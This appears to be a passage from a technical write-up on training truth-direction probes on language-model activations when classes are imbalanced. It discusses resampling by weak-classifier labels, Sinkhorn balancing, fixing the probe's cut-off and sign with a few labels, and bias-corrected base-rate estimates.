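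The classifier's errors on the larger class outnumber its correct predictions of the smaller one. If 90 per cent of the questions are "yes" questions and the classifier is 80 per cent accurate on each class, 69 per cent of the questions it labels "no" are really "yes" questions. A training set made up only of questions labelled "no" would therefore still be skewed.

Resampling also makes the weak classifier's prediction a perfectly balanced feature. If the activations encode whatever led to that prediction, a probe that favours high variance may learn to copy the classifier, including its errors. The method in the weak-to-strong work's footnote on unbalanced data has a similar weakness, since it takes the class proportions from a weak model.

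If the classifier's error rates are known, it is better to correct the predicted share as above and use the result as the target for Sinkhorn balancing. This leaves the training data unchanged.

### A few labels for the cut-off

If a probe has the right truth direction but the wrong cut-off, a small labelled sample may be enough to correct it. In the earlier example with a base rate of 0.9, "yes" questions scored 0.4a on average after centring and "no" questions scored −3.6a, with noise of standard deviation a. A cut-off at zero gave 69 per cent accuracy.

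Suppose someone labels 50 random questions, and 45 of the answers are "yes" and five are "no". A cut-off halfway between the average scores of the two groups falls at −1.6a, give or take about 0.24a. Accuracy on new questions is then usually between 96 and 98.5 per cent. The labels also settle the probe's sign, which CCS does not determine.

One could instead use the labelled sample to estimate the base rate and train with that estimate as the target. With 50 labels, the estimate is typically wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points at a base rate of 0.9. A hard constraint with this target forces the classifier to mislabel about 3 to 4 per cent of examples, compared with 40 per cent under equipartition.

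Combining a few correct labels with many predictions can make the estimate more precise. Egami and Shin describe methods that measure the predictions' bias on a random labelled sample and correct for it. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" to 27 per cent of all questions and to 28 of 100 labelled ones, of which only 12 are "yes" questions. Its measured bias is 16 points, so the corrected share is 11 per cent. This requires no assumption about the classifier's errors, but it is more precise than using the labels alone only if the classifier is accurate enough. With the error rates used above, the simplest version of this correction has a standard error of 4 points, compared with 3 points for the share of "yes" questions among the 100 labelled ones.

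Labelling a random sample is inefficient when one class is rare. At a base rate of 0.99, a random sample of 50 questions contains only "yes" questions 60 per cent of the time. In that case, it is more useful to label the questions the probe ranks lowest, where most of the "no" questions should be. If "no" answers are no more common there than elsewhere, the probe has probably learned the wrong direction, and moving the cut-off won't help.
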